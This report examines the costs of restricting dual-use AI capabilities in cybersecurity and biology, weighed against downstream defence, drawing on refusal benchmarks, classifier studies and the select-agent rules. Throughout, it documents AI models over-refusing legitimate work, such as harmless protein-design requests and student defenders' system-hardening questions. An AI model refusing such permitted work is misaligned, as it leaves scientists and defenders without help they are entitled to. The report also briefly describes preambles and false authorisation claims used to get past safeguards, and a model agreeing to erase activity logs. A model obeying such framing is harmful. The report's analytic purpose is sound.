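# Estimating the Costs of Restricting AI Capabilities and of Defending Against Their Misuse

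## What are the two cost curves, and why do they matter?

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Finding flaws in software is one example. Maintainers and criminals do this in much the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. A maintainer can then repair the flaw, while a criminal can use it to break in. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of a programme built around the model, lists a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

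Society has two broad ways to limit the harm from such a model. Capability restriction means keeping some users from the capability by refusing requests, applying filters, removing the ability from the model, limiting access to approved users, or withholding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Downstream defence means reducing harm once the capability is available, through measures such as patching, screening, detection and recovery. Anthropic used both. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software first. A defender-first window is a head start of this kind for selected defenders.

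Restriction takes a useful tool away from people who would have done good with it, and defence takes up the time of people who check findings, write patches and install them. To decide how much of each to have, a policymaker needs two marginal cost curves, which plot the cost of one further step of each measure against how much of that measure is already in place. Both curves probably slope upwards. A model that refuses to write an attack on a named power station inconveniences almost nobody, but if it also refuses to discuss memory errors, it inconveniences every student of programming. In defence, an old hospital scanner is harder to patch than a browser that updates itself.

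### Modifying capabilities and adapting to them

The division between restriction and defence follows a distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a causal chain with five links: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and wider damage follows from that. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the later ones, by making harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence) or containing the damage afterwards (remedy).

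A gang might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's records system. The developer could act early in the chain by withholding the model or using filters to block the request. If the gang has the model anyway, a credible threat of prosecution may still deter it. A patch may stop the break-in, and backup copies may keep the wards running if the break-in succeeds. The term "downstream defence" covers all of these later measures.

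Bernardi and colleagues argue for more adaptation partly on grounds of cost. Restriction gets harder as models get cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restriction also affects legitimate users. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and medical researchers, a conflict Bernardi and colleagues call the Use-Misuse Tradeoff. They don't estimate the cost of either restriction or adaptation. Their examples show which interventions exist, and they expressly make no claim about the merits of any of them.

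That gap matters for policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats limiting AI-assisted cyberattacks without holding back defensive innovation as a central challenge for policymakers. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi describes the debate between advocates of free release and advocates of restriction as a "battle of ideology rather than empirics". An empirical debate would need estimates of the two curves.

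In practice, restriction happens in steps. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026. Below the first tier, any customer can use the company's generally available models to look for flaws in their own code, but Anthropic acknowledges that filters may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Defense Access, the lowest tier, allows both kinds of work. Red Team Access adds the development of attack tools for authorised tests, for up to 75 people in an organisation, and Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25. The target time for a decision is two days at the lowest tier and two weeks at the middle one, where demand has made reviews take longer than that; the top tier has no target. Moving one kind of work up a tier is one step of restriction, and its marginal cost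 is whatever is lost because of that move alone.

### What counts as a cost

The standard measure of a rule's cost in regulatory economics is its social cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its guidelines for economic analyses, defines this as the sum of all the rule's opportunity costs, meaning the value of everything people give up because of the rule. Regulated firms' spending on compliance is only part of that sum. If the rule also makes a product more expensive and people buy less of it, they lose the net benefit of the units they no longer buy, and this loss doesn't appear in any firm's accounts.

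The same split applies to a security company that wants Red Team Access. The company must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. Whatever it adds to qualify is a compliance cost. Under the EPA's method, which measures costs against a baseline, controls the company already had would not count. The larger cost may be the tests it could not run while it waited for access or because a filter blocked them by mistake. Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into some false positives, which are legitimate requests wrongly treated as harmful.

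The foregone benefit of a restriction is the value of the legitimate uses, including defensive ones, that it prevents or delays, after allowing for what users can do with the next-best tool. That allowance can change the estimate a great deal. If another model finds the same flaw an hour later, the restriction has delayed the discovery by only an hour. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls a tool an adequate substitute if it gives a user the restricted capability well enough for the task at hand, and notes that a model may be adequate for finding flaws but not for deploying patches.

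A defender who loses access to one model can't assume that another will give the same results. The security vendor Echo ran three leading models over the same open-source software, with the same search method and the same checks. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 121 distinct potential issues survived the checks. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, and one was found by all three. Part of this difference may be due to chance in where each model looked.

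Costs need to be kept separate from transfers, and the EPA warns that analysts easily confuse the two. A transfer moves money from one party to another without using up resources. The usage credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing, worth up to $100 million, are a transfer because the partners gain what Anthropic forgoes by not charging them. The social cost is the computing, electricity and staff time that the work uses. That could be well under $100 million, or well over it once the time the partners' own engineers spend reading the results is counted. Similarly, when a software company pays an outside researcher a bounty for reporting a flaw, the bounty is a transfer and the cost is the researcher's time.

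### The planner's problem

Imagine a planner who cares about the total for society. Let r stand for the level of restriction and d for the level of defence, each running from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let L(r, d) be the expected harm that remains, also called the residual loss, and let C_R(r) and C_D(d) be the social costs of the two measures. The planner chooses r and d to make this sum as small as possible:

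L(r, d) + C_R(r) + C_D(d)

Suppose the planner considers a little more restriction. The extra step adds its marginal cost, C_R′(r), and it removes some harm, −∂L/∂r. While the harm removed is larger than the cost added, the step is worth taking. Once it is smaller, the planner has gone too far. The same reasoning applies to defence, so at the best mix

C_R′(r) = −∂L/∂r  and  C_D′(d) = −∂L/∂d

At the best level of each measure, its marginal cost equals the marginal harm it prevents, except at the ends of the scale. If even the first step of restriction costs more than the harm it prevents, the best r is 0, and if the last step is still worth its cost, the best r is 1.

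Climate policy poses a similar problem, where cutting emissions corresponds to restricting AI capabilities and adapting to climate change corresponds to defending against misuse. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes cost-benefit studies as weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the cost of adapting plus the damage that remains.

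In economics, two measures are complements if, when one becomes cheaper, it is best to use more of both. They are substitutes if it is best to use more of the one that became cheaper and less of the other. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, found that cutting emissions and adapting to climate change are generally substitutes, but can be complements where the cost of adapting depends on how much emissions are cut.

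A small example makes the rule concrete. Its numbers are pure invention. Let

L = 100(1 − r)(1 − d),  C_R = a·r²/2,  C_D = b·d²/2

With no measures at all, harm is 100. Restriction removes a share r of it and defence removes a share d of what is left. The constants a and b set how steeply the two marginal costs, a·r and b·d, rise. The rule gives two equations:

a·r = 100(1 − d)  and  b·d = 100(1 − r)

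If a and b are both 200, the best r and the best d are both 1/3. Doubling a makes restriction cost twice as much at every level, which lowers the best r to 1/7 (0.14) and raises the best d to 3/7 (0.43). The two measures are therefore substitutes in this example.

| Case | r | d | Residual loss | Cost of restriction | Cost of defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
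| Restriction only, a = 200 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Best mix, a = b = 200 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Best mix, a = 400, b = 200 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 49.0 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 71.4 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) A good deal of harm remains even at the best mix, because removing the rest would cost more than it is worth. A planner who assumed *a* was 200 when it was really 400 would restrict more than twice as much as they should.

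The rule only finds candidates for the best mix, and a candidate can be worse than using one measure alone. If a and b are both 80, the two equations give r = d = 5/9, at a total of 44.4. Complete restriction with no defence costs only 40, and so does complete defence with no restriction. When both measures are cheap and each makes the other less useful, paying for both is wasteful. In this example, the mix given by the equations is the true minimum only if a times b exceeds 10,000.

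No such planner exists. Developers make many of the decisions about restriction, while hospitals, software maintainers and governments pay for much of the defence, so the costs can fall on the wrong people even when the total to be minimised is right. Commey's model includes a private laboratory that weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears itself, so its choice may differ from the planner's. The IPCC records a related criticism of climate models, that they ignore the distance between the people who must cut emissions and the people who must adapt.

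### Why the curves are hard to observe

When a restriction prevents someone from using a model, the lost benefit goes unrecorded, so researchers have to infer it from a comparison. A developer's log may record that a filter refused a request, but not the flaw the user would have found, and it has no entry for people who never applied for access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large US firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from the model throughout. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, a rise of about 36 per firm per month.

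This is good evidence that access had some value to those who had it, but it does not measure the foregone benefit. Anthropic picked the participants from among the world's largest software producers, and a volunteer who maintains one small program might gain much more or much less from the model. Mosk could count disclosed flaws but not those still hidden in the code, and could not see whether users installed the patches. Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into the programme, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck could trace only 217 fixed flaws to it, compared with thousands reported.

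A second difficulty is that restriction can itself raise the cost of defence. On 12 June 2026 the White House issued a directive banning foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everybody (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*), so American security teams lost access too.

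Commey shows how the same thing can happen more slowly. In the model, well-resourced attackers and scattered defenders both look for a substitute while a restriction is in force, and the restriction gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At Commey's baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, the average wait is about 1.05 years for an attacker and 1.43 years for a defender. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Restriction delays opportunistic attackers most, because they have few other routes to the capability. Partly for this reason, Commey does not conclude that release is generally better.

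In the planner's problem, this means that C_D depends on r as well as d. Suppose complete restriction would double the cost of any given level of defence, so that C_D = (1 + r)·b·d²/2, with a and b back at 200. The best d drops from 0.33 to 0.24, but the best r rises slightly, to 0.35, because each step of restriction prevents more harm when less defence is in place. If defence is cheaper to begin with, with b at 150, making its cost depend on r in the same way lowers the best r from 0.25 to 0.22. Proof that restriction hurts defenders would therefore not settle whether society should restrict less.

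Restriction may also make defence cheaper. A defender-first window, for example, restricts access so that defenders can patch before attackers have the tool. If the saving is large enough, restriction and defence become complements, which is the special case that Ingham and colleagues identified for the climate. An analyst who allows for such links must also avoid double counting. If a flaw stays open because a maintainer had no access to a model, the loss can count as a forgone benefit or as a higher cost of defence, but not as both.

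Finally, both curves move as models improve. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. In November, a journalist with no coding experience took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use, using two free AI models (Otto 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). Flaws are far easier to find in a plugin than in OpenBSD, so this does not show that free models match Mythos Preview. But once free tools can do a task, restricting it does little harm to legitimate users and stops few attackers. An estimate of either effect may be badly out of date after a year.

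## What do biology and medicine lose when models are restricted?

Developers that worry about biological weapons commonly add a filter to their models. The filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, scores each query by how much it resembles an attempt to cause harm and blocks any query that scores above a threshold. A vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters human cells may score about the same as a bioterrorist's, so every threshold lets some misuse through and blocks some legitimate work. Lowering the threshold blocks more of both. A developer that knows how much more of each it would block can work out a rough marginal cost curve, which shows how much additional legitimate work is lost for each further reduction in misuse.

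### From error rates to a marginal cost curve

Suppose that scientists send a model one million legitimate queries a month, and that each answer is worth $5 more to them than anything they could get from the next-best tool. The developer can choose between three settings. (None of these numbers is real.)

| Misuse blocked | Legitimate queries refused | Value lost per month | Cost of each further percentage point of misuse blocked |
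|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% (5,000) | $25,000 | about $280 |
| 95% | 2% (20,000) | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| 99% | 10% (100,000) | $500,000 | $100,000 |

To go from blocking 90% of misuse to blocking 95%, the filter refuses another 15,000 legitimate queries, worth $75,000. That buys five percentage points, at $15,000 each. The next four points cost $400,000, or $100,000 each. With N for the number of legitimate queries, v for the value of each, F for the share of them refused and B for the percentage of misuse blocked, the rule is

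marginal cost per point = N × v × ΔF / ΔB

The curve gets steep because filters catch the easy cases first. Even a lenient filter catches crude requests for a weapon, which few scientists make. The remaining misuse looks more like ordinary biology, so a filter strict enough to catch it also refuses more ordinary biology.

If each further point prevented $50,000 of harm a month, a planner would choose the 95% setting, because the last step, to 99%, costs twice what it saves. The average cost at 99% is only about $5,000 per point, so a planner who went by the average would wrongly choose 99%.

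This calculation leaves out a good deal, including the differences in value between queries and the fact that filters don't refuse at random. Suppose 1% of the queries concern pathogens and are worth $100 each, while the rest are worth about $4, so the average is still $5. If every refusal at the most lenient setting falls on a pathogen query, the monthly loss is $500,000 instead of $25,000.

Counting refusals in the log can overstate or understate the loss. A user who rephrases a question and gets an answer has lost only a minute or two, probably worth less than $5. Someone who tries four times and gives up adds four refusals to the log for one lost task. Users who stop asking add none, so if a group of virologists moves to another model, the filter's measured refusal rate falls.

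### Few refusals overall, many in biology

In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's filters for dangerous chemistry raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The increase in refusals is only 19 conversations, so chance could have changed the figure quite a lot. The developer pays for the extra computing on every query, including harmless ones. If a query costs one cent to answer, the extra computing costs $2,370 per million queries, which is small next to the $25,000 lost at the most lenient setting in the invented example.

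A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that uses much less compute. A probe, a very light classifier that reuses calculations the model has already made, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. During December 2025, the system ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and flagged 0.05% of queries.

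The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress, because the team's rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. The saving in computing is more convincing. The new system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the rebuilt one did, so if the rebuilt one added roughly 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1%. The new system was also harder to defeat, so it did not give up protection to reduce flagging and computing.

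If each refused query costs $5, a refusal rate of 0.05% would cost $2,500 per million queries. But that rate is a share of all traffic, including recipes, homework and computer code. If one query in a thousand concerned pathogens or toxins, and all the refusals were among those, the filter would be refusing half of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is some evidence of this kind of concentration.

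Two sets of tests from 2026 covered biology directly. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 requests for help with protein design to each of 19 models, five times per request. The requests came in matched sets of three, which described the same kind of task for different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under the tightest controls. The table shows the refusal rates for some of the models.

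| Model | Harmless human proteins | Dangerous pathogens | Toxins and most tightly controlled organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

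Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the harmless requests, but most of them refused few requests of any kind. Grok 4.20 was the exception, and comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6 gives a rough estimate of what stricter refusals cost. Opus refused 18.3 points more of the most sensitive requests and 30.3 points more of the harmless ones. If each refused harmless query costs $5 and users send a million harmless queries a month, each additional point of sensitive requests refused costs about $83,000 a month. The estimate is loose because the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides their filters.

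Opus 4.7 seems to make a poor trade-off on these tests. It refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 already refused all of the most sensitive requests, and refusals in the middle group rose by less than five percentage points. However, Weidener and colleagues used plain requests and did not test how well the models resisted attempts to get round the safeguards, so any improvement there would not appear in their data.

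Refusing 100% of the most sensitive requests can also block useful research. One of these requests was for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is a sensible way to start work on an antitoxin. Refusals also affect some kinds of biology work more than others. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

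*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks of the kind scientists now give to AI agents. It included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins to bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms, and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

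Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model processed the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter refused 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to alarming words more than to the underlying biology. If they are right, this loss could be reduced, because a filter that assessed the biology could refuse less routine work and catch more misuse.

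Asking models to assess danger has so far given mixed results. When the team asked agents to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of routine tasks, up from 4%.

Refusals do more damage in long tasks, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a filter refused 2% of steps, independently of one another, and any refusal ended the task, a 20-step task would fail about a third of the time. A refusal rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may therefore make an agent too unreliable for the same work.

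Neither set of tests is a sample of what biologists ordinarily ask. The routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* use many words like "pathogen", and the paper acknowledges that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of them. Both teams work at companies that would probably gain from looser filters, and newer models have replaced many of those they tested. A planner would want to know the share of biologists' queries that filters refuse, weighted by the value of each query. Developers may be able to estimate the unweighted share. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions, and the company could compare sessions like these with its refusal logs.

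### Letting verified biologists through

One way to reduce these losses is to verify who is using the model. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard as a consumer chatbot. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give vetted life scientists access to a less restricted version of the model.

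Verification makes N smaller in the formula above. Suppose verified scientists send 800,000 of the million queries and skip the filter. Assume also that refusals had been spread evenly across queries and that the verified accounts add no misuse. Going from 95% to 99% then costs $20,000 per percentage point instead of $100,000. If each point still prevents $50,000 of harm, the strictest setting is now worth its cost for everyone else. An access programme can therefore justify a stricter filter as well as soften its effects.

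If each blocked query costs $5, a check that takes $200 of staff time pays for itself once it has prevented 40 queries from being blocked. That makes it worthwhile for a virologist who runs into the filter every day, but less so for a student who does so twice a year. Students and people at small institutes may also struggle to produce the paperwork.

In a smaller trial, Weidener and colleagues told the models that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still refused every request in the two more sensitive groups. Refusing is reasonable because anyone can make that claim, but it leaves real researchers with no option except a formal programme or another model.

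### Taking knowledge out of the model

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This suits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats, to measure how much useful capability the models lose when that text is left out.

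The filtering itself used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. The pipeline first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier could then review those documents. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, which would cost under $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

The loss of useful text was larger. The strictest version removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. When the classifier reviewed the final-stage documents, the share removed fell to 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the documents the word list flagged in that stage were harmless.

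The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading, general knowledge, and high-school and college biology. The team left virology and medical genomics out of the test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That is a fair way to check whether filtering harms performance in other subjects, but it can't show what virologists and geneticists lose. The test of hazardous knowledge includes questions about viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy, so a model that fails those questions is less useful to a gene therapist.

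Other experiments suggest that the loss depends heavily on how much the developer removes. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, and the model kept its useful abilities.

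*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a far more thorough removal. The experiment targeted medicine and filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. For a model of 1.8 billion parameters, the effect on medical capability was equivalent to cutting training computation 7,000-fold, and the method was more effective in larger models. This precision is an advantage if the developer has drawn the boundary in the right place, but if the boundary takes in useful medicine, the model loses nearly all of that as well.

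The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 does little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. Such predictions would be useful to vaccine designers. The developers kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, so researchers looking for alternatives to antibiotics lost less. These results show which abilities the model lacks but not how valuable they would have been, and a specialised virology model may be an adequate substitute for some of the work.

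Once training is over, data filtering costs almost nothing per query, but the developer can't relax it for a verified scientist as easily as it can switch off a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for models that stay on the developer's servers. Their filtered models could still use biological information supplied with a question, so a developer could give trusted users a database of the missing material. Anthropic has tried a method called GRAM that might eventually allow access control inside the model. The company has not tested GRAM on its largest models, and it warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

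Outsiders know little about how much commercial developers remove from their training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered the data for an open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies reveal very little about this stage of training, partly for competitive reasons.

### What a lost use is worth

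Nobody has measured the number that the $5 in the invented example stands for. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, comes closest with a survey of 637 scientists. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. If a scientist's hour costs $60, seven hours a week comes to about $20,000 a year.

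Multiplying this by a refusal rate is a poor way to estimate what a restriction costs each scientist. The result is $10 a year with the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's traffic and $15,000 with the 76.6% rate from the protein-design tests. Better refusal rates alone would not fix the method.

The seven hours cover everything scientists do with AI, and most of that work would not trigger a biosecurity filter. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. A biologist who loses AI help with one enzyme can still get help with grant applications, so the average time saved will usually overstate the effect of a narrow restriction.

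The survey also covers AI as a whole, whereas a restriction usually removes one model's help with one kind of task. The loss may be small if another company's model can do the same task, but it can also be larger than it looks. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general chatbots and specialised models together for different parts of their work, so a filter that stops a chatbot from running a protein-design program also makes that program less useful.

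The value of an hour saved also depends on what scientists can do with it. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. For a biologist with a long queue for the laboratory, another quick hypothesis may be worth very little. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is right, whereas a predicted protein function has to be tested in a laboratory and in a living system.

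A few restricted uses could be worth far more than the time they save. If a treatment that will save 1,000 lives a year arrives a week late, about 19 people die who would have lived. The researcher's lost week is trivial by comparison. Very few refused queries can matter that much, but those few could outweigh all the rest, and a survey of average hours saved would miss them.

The seven-hour estimate is itself uncertain. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI, and they estimated their own savings. Hall reports that among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the scientists had not already subtracted checking time from their estimates, someone who reported saving seven hours and spent a quarter of them checking would have saved about five.

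### The select-agent rules

Nobody has measured how AI restrictions affect scientific output, but an older restriction on biologists offers a useful comparison. The United States keeps a list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. A 1996 law created the list and set rules for transferring the agents between laboratories, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. After somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, Congress restricted who could have access to the agents through the USA PATRIOT Act, then strengthened oversight further with the Bioterrorism Act of 2002.

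*Pathogen Security* describes the worry, raised by Casadevall and Relman, that these rules might hold back research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. Their worry is a biological version of the point in Commey's model that restriction can raise the cost of defence.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for such damage in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They compared the scientific literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and was not on the select agent list.

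By most measures, select-agent research grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and newcomers each year and more organisations working together. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although some had expected it to. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Authors also entered and left the field faster, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

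Select-agent research came to produce far fewer papers per million dollars of US research funding, making each paper roughly two to five times as expensive. If the rules caused all of this change, a $100 million programme after 2002 produced only as many papers as $20 million to $50 million had before, an implied loss of $50 million to $80 million.

The rules almost certainly did not cause all of the fall in papers per dollar. The anthrax letters led to a large increase in biodefence funding around the time of the new laws. If funding rises sixfold and papers double, papers per dollar fall by two-thirds even if the rules have no effect. New money often pays for buildings and equipment first, and papers follow years later. It may also go to weaker projects once the best ones have funding. Research on *Klebsiella* had no comparable surge in funding, so a comparison with it can't separate the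 effect of the rules from that of the money.

*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that government agencies that worked with these agents added stricter security programmes of their own, so the laws were not the only new rules. A count of papers also leaves out vaccines and defence work that researchers could not publish. A two- to fivefold rise in cost is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

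The study is still useful for thinking about AI because it shows that rules can do harm that a count of papers would miss. An AI restriction could likewise make each result in a well-funded field more expensive even as total output rose. But Dias and colleagues measured the average effect of a bundle of rules about physical materials. They could not isolate the effect of any single rule, which a marginal cost curve for AI restrictions would require.

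## What do cyber defenders lose when models are restricted?

Filters against cyberattacks are likely to interrupt a larger share of legitimate work in security than pathogen filters do in biology. Few biologists need to ask about dangerous pathogens, but people who defend computer networks deal with attacks every day. A defender who finds malicious software on a server has to work out what it does before removing it. Someone deciding which flaw to patch first has to know whether an attacker could use it.

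### Why the requests look alike

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give a series of example requests that shows where attack and defence overlap. One is to scan a private codebase for the most common kinds of web security flaw. A programmer might ask for this before releasing a product, and so might a thief who has just stolen the code. The next adds writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack) for any flaw the scan finds. Attackers need exploits, but defenders also write them to prove that a flaw is real. The last adds finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them, which hardly any defender has reason to ask for.

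A user's explanation is a poor guide to their intent, because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to download files likely to contain passwords and then erase the activity logs. They made the same request with two different preambles, and all three models refused one version and complied with the other. Experts rated the request's defensive value as limited, so the models were probably wrong to comply.

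Linder and colleagues want developers to judge the content of a request instead. They rate it on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how harmful that attack would be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last two correspond roughly to v and N in the formula for a biology filter's marginal cost. A developer using these ratings would begin by restricting the last request in the series, and each step back towards plain scanning would hurt defenders more. The ratings are expert judgements, though, and an attacker can still split an attack into requests that each look harmless.

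### Refusals in a student competition

The most detailed count of refused defensive requests comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from the competition and three models' responses. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned event, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

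Refusals were 2.72 times as frequent when a request contained one of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" or "payload". Refusals were also more frequent when students said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the blue team (the defending side). The group sizes in this table are approximations derived from the published percentages.

| Requests | Share refused | Number of requests |
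|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 2,390 |
| With a security-sensitive word | 30.5% | about 120 |
| Without one | 11.2% | about 2,270 |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% | about 130 |
| Without one | 11.6% | about 2,260 |
| With both a sensitive word and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% | about 10 |

The 50% rate is based on about ten requests. Only about one request in 20 contained a sensitive word, so roughly 255 of the 291 refusals came from requests with none. A developer who stopped its models from reacting to these words would therefore prevent only a small share of the refusals. A further test by Campbell and colleagues supports this. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used only the sensitive words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57.

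Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation marks a request as sensitive, or resembles the false claims that people use to get round safeguards. When they rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to the second attempt, since retrying only refused requests cannot raise the refusal rate.

Refusal rates also differed greatly by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents, and none about analysing logs. The hardening result is the strangest, because refusing to explain how to lock down a server hinders defenders and prevents almost no harm, as the advice is of little use to an attacker.

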